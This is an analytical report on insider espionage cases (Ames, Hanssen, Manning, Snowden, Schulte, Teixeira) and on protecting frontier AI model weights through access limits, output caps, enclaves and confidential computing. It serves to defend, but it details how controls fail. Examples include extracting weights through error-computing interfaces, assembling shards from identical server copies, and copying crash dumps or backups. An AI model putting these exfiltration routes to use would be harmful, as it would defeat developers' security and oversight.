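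A company can limit how much access each job requires, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe compartments as the primary structural defence against sophisticated insiders, including planted ones. If a company divides 3,400 documents equally among 20 compartments, a planted employee who stays in one compartment for two years can take 170 of them. Separate encryption keys help limit the loss to those 170, because control of one compartment's systems doesn't give access to the others.

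However, an intelligence service could place several people in different compartments, or one employee could move between them. Somebody who joins a new compartment every year knows the contents of five after five years, even if the company ends their access to each old one. At ISL5, such transfers are rare and require a formal review and, where appropriate, a cooling-off period. At ISL4, the study also recommends rotating people in high-privilege roles so that a stand-in may notice misuse, but rotation across compartments widens what each person knows. Administrators and senior managers often need to work across compartments, and American spies have repeatedly collected material from outside their own compartments.

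Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that planted employees remain hard to detect. At ISL5 they introduce vetting to government standards, which they consider a more direct but imperfect defence.

### Know-how that leaves with people

Compartments work best on files and do less to stop elicitation, which draws information out of people in conversation. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend training at ISL2 and reviews of publications at ISL4. At ISL5 they would forbid any discussion of protected insights outside approved secure areas. No technical control can enforce that ban in a private conversation, so it depends on staff following it.

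Some know-how has never been written down, such as which approaches failed, or what an experienced researcher looks for when a training run starts to go wrong. This tacit knowledge partly protects the developer, because an intruder on the network can't copy it and a stolen recipe may be hard to use without it. But researchers take it with them wherever they go.

RAND's experts thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees. Some former employees may not realise that they know trade secrets. Suppose a compartment has ten researchers, 15% leave each year, and the company replaces everyone who goes. The chance that nobody leaves the compartment in two years is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. With three researchers it is 0.85⁶, or about 38%, so even a very small compartment will probably lose someone. Many leavers will not join a competitor, and most of those who do may keep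 their agreements, but a leaver who talks doesn't have to get past any of the company's controls.

A leaver is still a smaller problem than an intruder who stays. In the first section's formula for the loss, S + f × T, the leaver takes S, the knowledge from the compartments they belonged to, but gets no new material after that. That knowledge also loses value quickly if methods keep improving at their recent pace. Reading people out therefore turns continuing access into a single loss, and short access lists keep that loss small. Reading people out stops working if the leaver stays friends with former colleagues who keep talking to them about their work.

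## Spies who crossed intelligence compartments: Ames, Hanssen, Manning and Snowden

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, kept visiting former colleagues in offices he had left, discussed classified cases with them and passed what he heard to his Russian handlers. Hanssen, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, the army analyst Chelsea Manning and the NSA contractor Edward Snowden all worked for agencies with clearances and need-to-know rules, and all four took far more than their tasks required. Official inquiries examined each case, so the four cases are some of the best public evidence on how compartments fail against someone with a genuine account.

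### Ames, whose job covered everyone's cases

Ames spied for the Soviet Union, and then for Russia, from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. In September 1983 the CIA had made him head of the branch that checked Soviet operations for signs of betrayal. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), this job let him get access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers anywhere in the world, because he had to read sources' files to judge whether the sources were genuine. Ames started with legitimate access to most of what Moscow wanted, unlike the intruder in the 20-compartment model, who started in one compartment.

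On 13 June 1985 Ames put five to seven pounds of cables (equivalent to 500 to 700 sheets of ordinary American office paper) into plastic bags and carried them out of CIA headquarters. The cables identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. In the late 1970s the CIA had introduced random searches of people leaving its buildings, but it soon dropped them because staff found them inconvenient. Ames could also meet his Soviet contact openly, because the CIA and the FBI had approved the meetings so that he could assess the man as a possible source.

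As many as 30 CIA and FBI operations failed or ran into trouble in 1985 and 1986, and the Senate committee counted ten agents who were executed. Ames later admitted giving Moscow information on more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases.

Edward Lee Howard, a second traitor in the same division, had much narrower access. He learned about certain Moscow operations while training for a post there. The CIA dismissed him in 1983, and he sold what he knew in 1985. In 1988 investigators counted 16 recruited agents whom the Soviets had uncovered. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known details of seven more, but he could not have known about the other six. Because his briefing was limited, he could have exposed at most ten of the 16, and perhaps only three.

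In January 1986, after the first arrests, the division imposed what the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls "draconian measures". It greatly reduced the number of people who could see new Soviet cases and limited messages from the field to the few employees working on them. The new cases appeared to survive. This is the closest the Ames affair comes to a test of a compartment, but it is a weak test because Ames had left for language training in October 1985 and moved to Rome in July 1986. The KGB had also told him that it regretted arresting so many sources at once, so it had a reason to leave new ones alone.

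Several years later, some officers concluded from the survival of the new cases that whatever had caused the losses was no longer doing harm. A compartment that limits a spy's reach can also prevent the losses that would show the spy is still there.

The CIA meanwhile kept giving Ames new access. After Rome, he spent three months in 1989 in a post that exposed him to virtually all of the division's operations in Western Europe. He sat on a promotion panel, which gave him the identities and personnel records of every operations officer at one grade. In his next job he could see data on double agents controlled by the United States. A colleague had reported his unexplained wealth in November 1989, but the CIA first took the suspicions into account in assigning him in December 1991, when it moved him to the Counternarcotics Center.

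His access then shrank. In 1992 he wrote to the KGB, "My lack of access frustrates me". The complaint was partly about delivery, because by then he was leaving material at hidden drop sites, which held less than the bundles he had handed over in Rome. The limits on his access were also loose. In June 1993 the FBI found about 144 classified documents in his office, most of them unrelated to his duties. A change in the computer system that autumn gave him access to still more, and he copied cables onto floppy disks. His last meeting with a handler was in Bogotá at the start of November 1993, and the Senate committee concluded that he had no chance to pass this material on before his arrest.

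Short access lists also help investigators. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI unit found that 198 CIA employees had had access to the lost cases, and gave priority to 29 of them. Earlier, the only CIA investigator assigned to the losses had spent a year on the finances of one employee, whose money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. At that pace, one investigator would take almost two centuries to check 198 people and a decade to check ten. In the formula S + f × T, a short list therefore reduces both the amount within reach and T, how long a spy lasts.

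### Hanssen and the case database

Hanssen spied in three periods, from 1979 to 1981, 1985 to 1991 and 1999 to 2001. The Webster Commission's *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) reports that he gave his handlers about 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks. His information contributed to the execution of at least three sources, according to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

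Some of the boundaries that should have stopped Hanssen did not exist. When he was new to the FBI's New York office and still assigned to a criminal squad, he spent hours reading Soviet espionage files in a closed-file room that nobody monitored, and he identified some of the bureau's most significant Soviet sources there.

Hanssen also gained access through his jobs. In the early 1980s he worked in the unit that justified the FBI's intelligence budget to Congress, and he received sensitive information from every part of the Intelligence Division. An office that has to explain every secret programme to get it funded creates the same problem as Ames's counterintelligence branch, even though it runs no operations. Hanssen then moved to the unit that analysed Soviet cases. He told investigators that its broad access made returning there in 1987 "overwhelmingly attractive".

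The FBI did not take away Hanssen's old access when he changed posts. According to the Webster Commission, he walked into units where he had worked some time before, logged on to their separate computer systems and retrieved the identities of foreign agents. In 1993 he returned to his old section and generated summaries of double-agent cases from a system he had set up.

From 1995 Hanssen spent six years as the FBI's liaison at the State Department, a job that took a few hours a day. The bureau gave him a computer there with a connection to Automated Case Support, its database of investigations. Route Fifty's *Cyber Eye* (2002) notes that the FBI could restrict files in the database to particular people. But the restrictions worked only if staff applied them properly, and Hanssen opened about 500 case files that staff had not properly restricted, according to a Webster Commission passage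 quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*. The FBI's head of security said in *Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser, Assistant Director, Security* that Hanssen did not need to hack the system because his legitimate permissions let him browse it. Hanssen said, "Any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system."

In spring 1999, Hanssen found documents in the FBI's database about its search for a Russian spy, who was Hanssen himself. The FBI had meant to keep these documents out of the database because many people distrusted its security, but careless and poorly trained staff uploaded them. The investigators suspected a CIA officer, and Hanssen learned that officer's real name within a day.

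The database could record searches, and Hanssen often searched it for his own name and address. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI reviewed these records only after an allegation of wrongdoing, so nobody noticed. Without routine review, logging leaves d, the chance of detecting each crossing, at practically zero.

Poor compartments also protected Hanssen from investigators. In late 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had arrested its two best KGB sources, and set up a task force to find out why. The task force could not work out who in the FBI had had access to the two cases, because document controls were poor and staff had ignored need-to-know. It investigated no FBI employee who knew of the cases, and in September 1987 it reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the bureau. The CIA, by contrast, was able to draw up an access list of 198 names.

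Hanssen understood that a short access list could expose a spy. In 1985 he offered the KGB documents from some of the most tightly compartmented American projects, and he sent them despite warning that "as a collection" they pointed to him. The FBI identified him in late 2000 and watched him for about three months. His searches apparently did not reveal the investigation, since he still went to a final drop site in February 2001, where agents arrested him.

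### "Need to share", and what Manning could open

The Webster Commission partly blamed a clash of cultures, in which criminal investigators, who solve cases by sharing information, saw restrictions as an obstacle. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior FBI officials removed some access restrictions from Automated Case Support because these had slowed the investigation. As a result, people across the FBI could read information from intelligence wiretaps, which criminal investigators may use only under tight legal limits. Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002) notes that officials removed the restrictions only about eight months after Hanssen's arrest. The commission accepted that the decision might have made operational sense, but criticised officials for making it essentially without involving the security staff.

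In 2004 the 9/11 Commission gave the opposite view national backing. It found that agencies had held pieces of the plot without putting them together. The CIA, for example, knew about the travel of two future hijackers but did not tell the FBI in time. The commission argued that agencies faced penalties for sharing too much and none for sharing too little, and it wanted a "need-to-share" culture to replace "need-to-know". This was a strong argument, because the person who most needs a document may not know it exists and so can't ask for it.

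The State Department had traditionally sent each diplomatic cable to a list of addressees. By the time Manning was an army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad, it was also putting many cables into a searchable database on the military's network for Secret information, which hundreds of thousands of people could use. Her work concerned the fighting in Iraq, but she could read cables from American embassies all over the world. One of the first documents she passed to WikiLeaks was a cable about Iceland's banking dispute.

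According to Manning's statement to her 2013 court-martial and the evidence there, she collected the material in the roughly five months before her arrest in May 2010. She used an ordinary download program to copy the cables and carried data out of a secure room on a disc. WikiLeaks received about 250,000 cables and nearly half a million military incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Manning crossed no technical boundary to open any of it, because a Secret clearance was enough for access on that network.

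The database held only cables that their writers had marked for wide distribution, so Manning could not reach the more sensitive ones sent to named officials. The releases also contained nothing classified Top Secret, but that owes more to her choices than to any barrier, because she had a Top Secret clearance and could use a network at that level.

In late 2010 the State Department cut the database off from the Secret network and went back to relying on addressed cables. This removed an easy way to copy cables in bulk, but also much of the benefit of sharing them. A limit on the rate of downloads would have kept more of that benefit. At 100 cables a day, which is more than most analysts would read in a normal day, copying 250,000 would take almost seven years.

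### Snowden and administrator rights

Snowden worked for the NSA in Hawaii as a contractor, employed first by Dell and from March 2013 by Booz Allen Hamilton. He took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's audit *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). That averages roughly 5,000 a day.

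For much of that time Snowden was a systems administrator. Administrators need wide permissions to keep machines running, and NSA officials said in 2013 that his duties had included moving sensitive documents to safer parts of the internal network, so copying in bulk looked like part of his job. He later told a Hong Kong newspaper that he had taken the Booz Allen job to get more material. He therefore also gained wider access by changing posts, as Ames and Hanssen had.

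The House Intelligence Committee's 2016 review portrayed Snowden as a disgruntled employee who began copying in bulk in July 2012, soon after a dispute with managers. It concluded that most of the documents had nothing to do with programmes affecting Americans' privacy. Barton Gellman, a journalist who had received files from Snowden, published a rebuttal listing factual errors in its account of his life. The committee had not interviewed Snowden or potential prosecution witnesses.

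Most of this dispute concerns Snowden's motives, which matter little for judging the NSA's barriers. The size of the theft matters more, but it is also uncertain. Officials estimated that he removed 1.5 million documents, while journalists have said they received far fewer. Even a tenth of the official estimate would be far more than any administrator needed to read.

Some material apparently stayed out of Snowden's reach. The published files use code names for the American telephone companies that gave the NSA access to their cables, and in 2015 reporters had to identify the companies from other details. This fits the agency's practice of keeping its most sensitive facts in separate compartments, though the journalists also withheld much of what they had.

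### What the NSA repaired

In June 2013 the NSA began 40 measures called Secure-the-Net. They included a two-person rule for entering data centres and machine rooms, a second proof of identity for administrators, and fewer people with special access. That summer Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, said it would cut its system administrators by about 90%.

Three years later the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General audited seven of the 40 measures. The auditors chose measures they thought carried higher risk and visited four sites not picked at random, so the results don't describe the whole programme.

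| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| New system with tiers of administrator access | In place |
| Count the administrators and remove unneeded rights | Done |
| Two people needed in data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place |
| Second proof of identity for administrators | Partly in place, missing for some high-risk users |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not fully in place |
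| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not achieved |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not achieved |

The auditors found unlocked server racks or other sensitive equipment at three of the four sites. Unlocked racks make it more important that the second person in a two-person rule watches the first. The rule does not stop an administrator from copying files over the network from a desk, so the limits on accounts and removable media mattered more against somebody like Snowden.

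Before the reforms, the NSA did not know how many "privileged users" it had, meaning people with more access than normal work requires. Its first count came from a hand-kept spreadsheet that it later could not produce. The agency removed some users' privileged access and made them reapply with a justification. Auditors accepted that this gave the NSA a reliable starting figure, but the number then rose steadily, although the agency had already reported a reduction.

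The agency also claimed to have reduced the number of people allowed to transfer data. Its old list had become corrupted, so in January 2014 it asked everyone who wanted the permission to apply. It calculated the reduction by comparing the number of applications with its own unsupported estimate of the earlier total, and it kept approving more people for the next year. The published audit redacts the numbers.

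FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a trade-press account of the audit, reports that the NSA did reduce its number of system administrators. This is compatible with its failure to reduce privileged users, who are a wider group. A persistent intruder is interested in anyone with privileged access, whatever their job title.

The NSA replied that it had acted quickly in an emergency, that no set of measures could eliminate the risk, and that it had improved its security while keeping its operations going. It added that policy changes, such as moving from need-to-know to need-to-share, had completely changed how its computer systems had to support its customers. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General accepted that some of the risk had fallen but stood by its findings, and criticised the agency for acting without a plan or a way to measure success. In June 2015 the NSA had told Congress that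 34 of the 40 measures were complete, but the auditors found that it had reported partly finished measures as complete. This is a reason to be wary of any organisation's own count of finished security tasks.

### Two more losses after the reforms

The CIA lost a large part of its hacking tools in 2016, three years after the Snowden leaks. WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. A CIA task force issued its report in October 2017, and a redacted version became public in 2020. The report found that the unit that built the tools had put speed ahead of security. Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments, staff shared administrator passwords, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely.

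The system did not monitor its users, so the task force could only estimate that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks about a year after it happened. The task force added that the agency might still not have known if a foreign state had taken the data and kept the theft secret.

A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former programmer in the unit, in 2022. Prosecutors said his managers had taken away his administrator rights, but he used another way into the server to restore it to a saved state from before the change. This gave him his old rights back, and he copied the backups. Backups belong to the shared administration layer, and these gave access to work from many projects. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the better-protected folder that held the finished versions of the tools.

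Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts, posted classified material in online chat groups for more than a year before his arrest in April 2023. His job required access to a Top Secret network, and he used it to read intelligence reports that he had no need to see. In a report released in December 2023, the Air Force Inspector General found that colleagues had noticed this as many as four times. Supervisors had told him to stop, but people who knew about the incidents did not report them fully to security officials. The wing had also encouraged its computer staff to attend intelligence briefings to help them understand the purpose of their work. The inspector general concluded that prompt reporting would probably have ended the leaks several months earlier.

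Snowden and Teixeira both had jobs looking after computers, and both could read what the computers held. A system can separate permission to maintain computers from permission to read their files, for instance by encrypting the files with keys that its administrators don't have, as RAND's framework calls for in compartments at ISL4.

### Where the boundaries held

| Person | Main way across | Period of access used | Taken, on public estimates | What seems to have stayed out of reach |
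|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | A job reviewing other people's cases | Nearly nine years | Information on over 100 cases | Possibly, new Soviet cases after January 1986 |
| Hanssen | A shared database, and jobs with broad access | 22 years, with gaps | About 6,000 pages and 26 disks | The final investigation of him |
| Manning | A shared database | About five months | 250,000 cables, nearly 500,000 incident reports | Cables with restricted distribution |
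| Snowden | Administrator rights | About ten months | About 1.5 million documents | Names of some cooperating companies |
| Schulte | Administrator rights and backups | Probably one copying session | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Probably, the finished tools |
| Teixeira | A network he maintained | More than a year | Hundreds of documents | No clear limit |

Ames and Hanssen carried out paper and disks over years, while Manning and Snowden took far more documents in months. Volume is a poor measure of harm, since a few pages from Ames were enough to get people killed. Faster collection mainly makes overly broad permissions more dangerous, because a spy can use all of that access before anybody reviews it.

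Nearly all of these losses came through a job, a database or an administrative account that already gave the spy access to many compartments, so the spy did not have to break into one. In the 20-compartment model, this case has probability q. Adding compartments within the reach of such a job or system would not have changed much. It would have been better to divide the job, restrict what the database showed by default, and stop administrators from reading the data they maintained.

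The boundaries that held limited access to a short list of people and kept the material off the widely shared system. The evidence for each is thin, because the spy's choices or an official guess could also explain the result. Inquiries also have more reason to describe what an agency lost than what it kept safe. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General wrote a 674-page report on Hanssen, classified above Top Secret, and published a 31-page summary.

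### The spies who never became famous

These six cases are among the most damaging known, so they are a biased sample. If a compartment limits a spy to a few documents, the case may end in a quiet dismissal or a short trial, and no commission investigates it. The Webster Commission, citing open sources, counts 117 Americans whom the government prosecuted for espionage between 1945 and 1990, or whose guilt was clear. Only a few are widely remembered.

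The bias could be large. Suppose that 100 employees become spies and compartments confine half of them. If 10% of the confined cases and 80% of the unconfined ones led to a public inquiry, the public would hear about 5 confined spies and 40 unconfined ones. Compartments would have failed in almost nine out of ten known cases, but in only half of all cases. The true proportions are unknown, so the famous cases are evidence of how compartments fail but not of how often they do.

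A second bias works in the opposite direction, because the known cases were easier to detect. Ames spent far beyond his salary, Hanssen searched for his own name, and the leaks from Manning, Snowden, Teixeira and WikiLeaks were public. A careful spy who read only what the job required, lived modestly and reported to a state that kept quiet would be much harder to find. The commission's figures leave out undetected espionage, which probably includes many spies of this kind. Compartments would still limit what such a spy could take, but the agency could not know that they had.

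## How many people and machines need a frontier model's weights

Almost nobody at an AI developer has to read model weights, whereas intelligence analysts have to read secret documents to do their jobs. The access list for weights can therefore be much shorter than any list for research know-how.

The number of machines with access to the weights is harder to limit than the number of people. The chips that train or run the model, called AI accelerators, each need some of the raw weights in memory to do their computation.

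### From the training run to the customer

| Stage | Systems that must read raw weights | People who need only outputs or a restricted interface | People who may need more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Every accelerator in the run | Researchers who follow the model's progress | A few engineers, when a run breaks |
| Storage | The programs that save and load copies | Nearly everyone | The few who approve new copies |
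| Fine-tuning | The accelerators doing the work | Researchers who choose the data and goals | Engineers who develop new methods |
| Evaluation | The accelerators running the model | Testers inside and outside the company | Almost nobody |
| Interpretability | The accelerators running the model | Researchers who need only summary results | Researchers who study the weights themselves |
| Serving | Every accelerator in the fleet | Customers, product and support staff | Engineers who make the model run faster |

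During training, each of thousands of accelerators holds a slice of the weights, called a shard, and updates it at every step. The researchers follow summary measurements, such as the model's prediction error. They need the weights themselves only if the run fails and someone has to inspect the numbers in memory to find the fault.

The training program regularly saves a complete copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't erase the progress made so far. A 90-day run that saved one every four hours and deleted none would leave 540 copies in storage. The last few dozen would be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model, so they need the same protection.

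RAND describes a way for researchers to fine-tune a finished model, meaning to train it further on chosen data, without seeing its weights. One interface takes the researcher's input and returns the output of the model's final layer. The researcher works out how that output should change, and a second interface passes the correction back through the model on the guarded server. RAND would open both interfaces only to trusted researchers, because a badly designed interface can leak the weights. For example, an engineer who is allowed to have the server compute any measure of error can easily use the results to extract the weights.

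Evaluators, including outside testers, usually need only the model's answers. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) call for shared language and common tiers for outsiders' access. The paper comes from RUSI, a British defence research institute, and Google supported the project. RAND's main concern is that a developer might give special users a separate interface without the usual limits and monitoring.

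Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its answers, is the hardest stage to restrict. RAND notes that popular software for this research and for debugging gives users full access to the weights. That software meets none of the conditions RAND sets for interfaces at SL3.

A developer that serves its model through several cloud companies has to put complete copies in each of them. Some customers also run a model on their own premises, so their administrators might also be able to copy it.

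### An illustrative count of copies

Suppose a model's weights consist of one trillion numbers, called parameters, and each takes up 2 bytes, for a total of 2 terabytes. One copy would fill at least 11 accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. By memory alone, a serving fleet of 10,000 such accelerators could hold up to about 900 copies.

A real fleet would hold fewer copies, because the accelerators also need memory for customers' conversations. If each server has eight accelerators and each copy gets two whole servers, the fleet has 1,250 servers and holds 625 copies.

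An intruder who controls one of these servers could have eight of the 11 shards, or 73% of the model. The other three could come from any other copy in the fleet, because the copies are identical. Many models use only part of their weights for each question, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

A useful count of the people and machines that can reach a frontier model's weights starts with the systems that hold the weights in readable form. It then adds the systems that can change what runs there, such as those that install software, store keys and manage machines, and finally the people who control any of these systems. A company could authorise only 20 people to copy the weights and still have 1,250 servers that hold them in readable form. Anyone who can change the software on those servers can also read the weights,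 even without that authorisation.

Using several clouds increases the number of people and machines with access to the weights, and a thief needs only one complete copy. If each of three clouds had a 5% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

### RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people

RAND's 2024 recommendations first reduce the number of places that hold the weights. At security level 2 (SL2), the weights stay on servers, not laptops. At SL3, the company keeps them in a few centrally managed locations, on machines that aren't used for less secure work, and employees can't make extra copies. No outside service has access, and nobody has permanent access.

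RAND then allows three kinds of restricted interface. The first offers only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as text in and text out. The second lets researchers run any code on the weights but strictly limits how much data can come out. The third gives them free use of the weights on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring or remove storage devices. RAND sets a limit on the number of people for each of the more powerful kinds of access:

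| Access at SL3 | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Run any code on the weights, with limited output | 100 |
| Work directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Make copies of the weights | 20 |

If nobody were on two lists, 170 people would have some form of flexible access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a number like this falls to around the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

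If each authorised person has a one in a thousand chance of being recruited by a spy service in a given year, the chance that the service recruits at least one is about 16% with 170 people and about 2% with 20. But the 170 don't all have the same access. Somebody who can extract data only slowly is much less dangerous than somebody who can copy the whole file, so the type of interface may matter more than the number of people.

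RAND also requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each new copy of the full weights. At least two people must approve any change to the code that guards the weights. If 20 people each have the same one in a thousand risk of being recruited by a spy service in a given year, the chance that it recruits two of them that year is about 0.02%, a hundredth of the chance that it recruits one.

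This benefit depends on the two approvals being independent. An intruder who has taken over two employees' laptops can propose a change on one and approve it on the other, perhaps overnight. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours to give other staff time to see the change and block it. The rule also fails if an administrator can force a change through or open the files directly.

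### How much an outbound limit can hold back

RAND's second interface relies on the size of the weights. In its SL3 example, total output per year stays below 1% of their size, or 20 gigabytes for the 2-terabyte model. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts.

These two suggestions conflict for a model of this size. Fifty researchers using their full quotas would take out 600 gigabytes a year, 30 times the 1% limit. A single dishonest researcher could shrink the model to a usable 500 gigabytes by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, but would still need almost 42 years to remove it. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, in which case the 50 accounts would need at most four months. The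 accounts therefore need a combined limit as well as individual quotas.

At SL4, RAND wants hardware to limit the total data leaving a protected installation, for instance with low-capacity cables. Its example limit is 5% of the weights per year.

That limit suits a research team far better than a public service. Suppose the fleet of 10,000 accelerators produces one million tokens of text a second, at about 4 bytes each. The customers' answers alone would total 4 megabytes a second, enough to carry out the whole 2-terabyte file in under six days. A limit of 5% of the file per year would allow only about 800 tokens a second, so the fleet would have to be split into 1,250 installations, each with its own limit. An intruder who got into all of them could still take the whole file in under six days.

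RAND's experts also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and almost free of side effects, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. This may be partly because they had different kinds of work in mind, since a few hundred researchers can work under a limit that would stop a commercial service.

### The weight enclaves of the SL5 standard

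*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer would have to build to protect weights against top-priority state operations. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 (March 2026) is a preliminary draft and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

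In this design, the developer builds a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the few systems that must read them for training, running, fine-tuning or interpretability. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Staff move larger amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

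Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in an enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there. An interpretability researcher who wants to try an idea on the weights would have to submit code for testing and wait for a signature. Experiments that haven't passed full human review run outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

Hardware caps the data leaving each enclave, so the cap holds even if nobody notices a theft. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the cap. They acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and suggest shrinking those outputs, for example by sending only the final answer without the model's hidden reasoning.

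The draft doesn't set a number of authorised people either. It sorts staff into five tiers by the harm they could do, and people in the top tier are the custodians of the weights. Operations on the weights need two people, including at least one custodian, and the draft suggests splitting the cryptographic key between them. Only custodians may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

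The two-person rule raises the number of custodians. Keeping two people in one secure area around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten people working 35 hours each. Three such sites would need about 30 people, more than the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted.

Another provision could raise the number of custodians much further. Thiergart and colleagues place every terminal on the isolated network inside a secure area, including terminals in remote offices. Taken literally, this would require each researcher at such a terminal to be a custodian or have one as an escort. A developer with several hundred researchers would then need several hundred custodians or a great many escorts, so the draft probably needs a separate rule for areas that contain no weights.

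The design also excludes public customers, because the isolated network has no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. In 2024, RAND also left public services out of its SL5 isolation requirement and called for research into specialised hardware that could protect them.

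### Encrypting the weights while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a server has to decrypt them before it can use them. The server's administrator can then read them in memory. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the chip, so the administrator no longer counts among the people with access to them.

The chip first proves cryptographically which hardware it is and what software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The developer's key system checks the proof and releases the weights in a form that only that chip can decrypt. The chip blocks the rest of the server from the memory it is using, decrypts the weights and computes the answer. It encrypts any data before sending it out, so the server never handles it unencrypted.

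RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for commercial use in mid-2024. Under RAND's conditions, the chip must resist physical tampering, and the key to the weights must never leave the protected part. Only audited and signed code may run there, and it must be unable to output anything except the model's response.

The chips on sale do not yet meet all these conditions. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected area in the server's main processor, and manufacturers don't claim that commercial designs resist physical attack. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this. The chip's own firmware could check the order of operations, as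 researchers have demonstrated in a design called Ascend-CC. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

Even with perfect confidential computing, anyone who can sign code for the chips could sign a program that outputs the weights, and the chip maker could build in a weakness. In the illustrative fleet, though, the developer would have to trust only a small group of signers and one or two suppliers, instead of everyone who administers the 1,250 servers.

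### What the companies have said

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and lists model weight security as a common component. The companies have described some of their controls, but mostly without numbers.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that access to its weights required authorisation from two people. It also said that it had started to limit outbound bandwidth from the systems holding the weights, but it didn't publish the limit. OpenAI said in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to the storage for its research weights, and that its research systems could connect only to internet addresses on an approved list. OpenAI had said in October 2023 that it did not distribute unreleased weights to anyone except its technology partner, Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's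 *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

Google DeepMind's safety framework states its security goals as levels on RAND's scale. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to restrict its most dangerous models to "a small number of experts" but did not say how many. Meta has since replaced that framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

None of these statements gives the number of people who can reach the weights. All except Google DeepMind's current framework are more than a year old, so the companies may have tightened their controls since. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart gave an outside estimate that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the companies do not publish their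 levels. RAND's SL2 still allows the full relevant development team access, so if she is right, the number of people with access at some companies could be well above 100.

### Where the controls fail

Administrators can get around an access list without being on it. Someone who manages the login system can add a 21st person to a list of 20, and someone who manages the keys can decrypt a backup. Security teams are also large. At SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. At a company of 3,000, that is 150 people, more than RAND would allow to run code on the weights. Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen by February 2024 and was due to double soon, according to a former employee in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). Security staff therefore shouldn't get access to the weights just because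 they protect them. RAND also recommends sending access records over a one-way link to a separate network, so that an administrator who misuses the weights can't edit the evidence.

Outages put pressure on a company to make exceptions to its limits on access to the weights. When a commercial service fails at night, engineers want to inspect the machine's memory, which contains the weights. A file saved after a crash could contain up to 192 gigabytes from each accelerator, and it may end up in an ordinary folder for error reports. Eleven such files could hold a complete model. At SL5, RAND would accept a longer outage and forbid connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. A company with paying customers will find that rule hard to follow, so it should at least protect crash files as strictly as the weights and delete them automatically.

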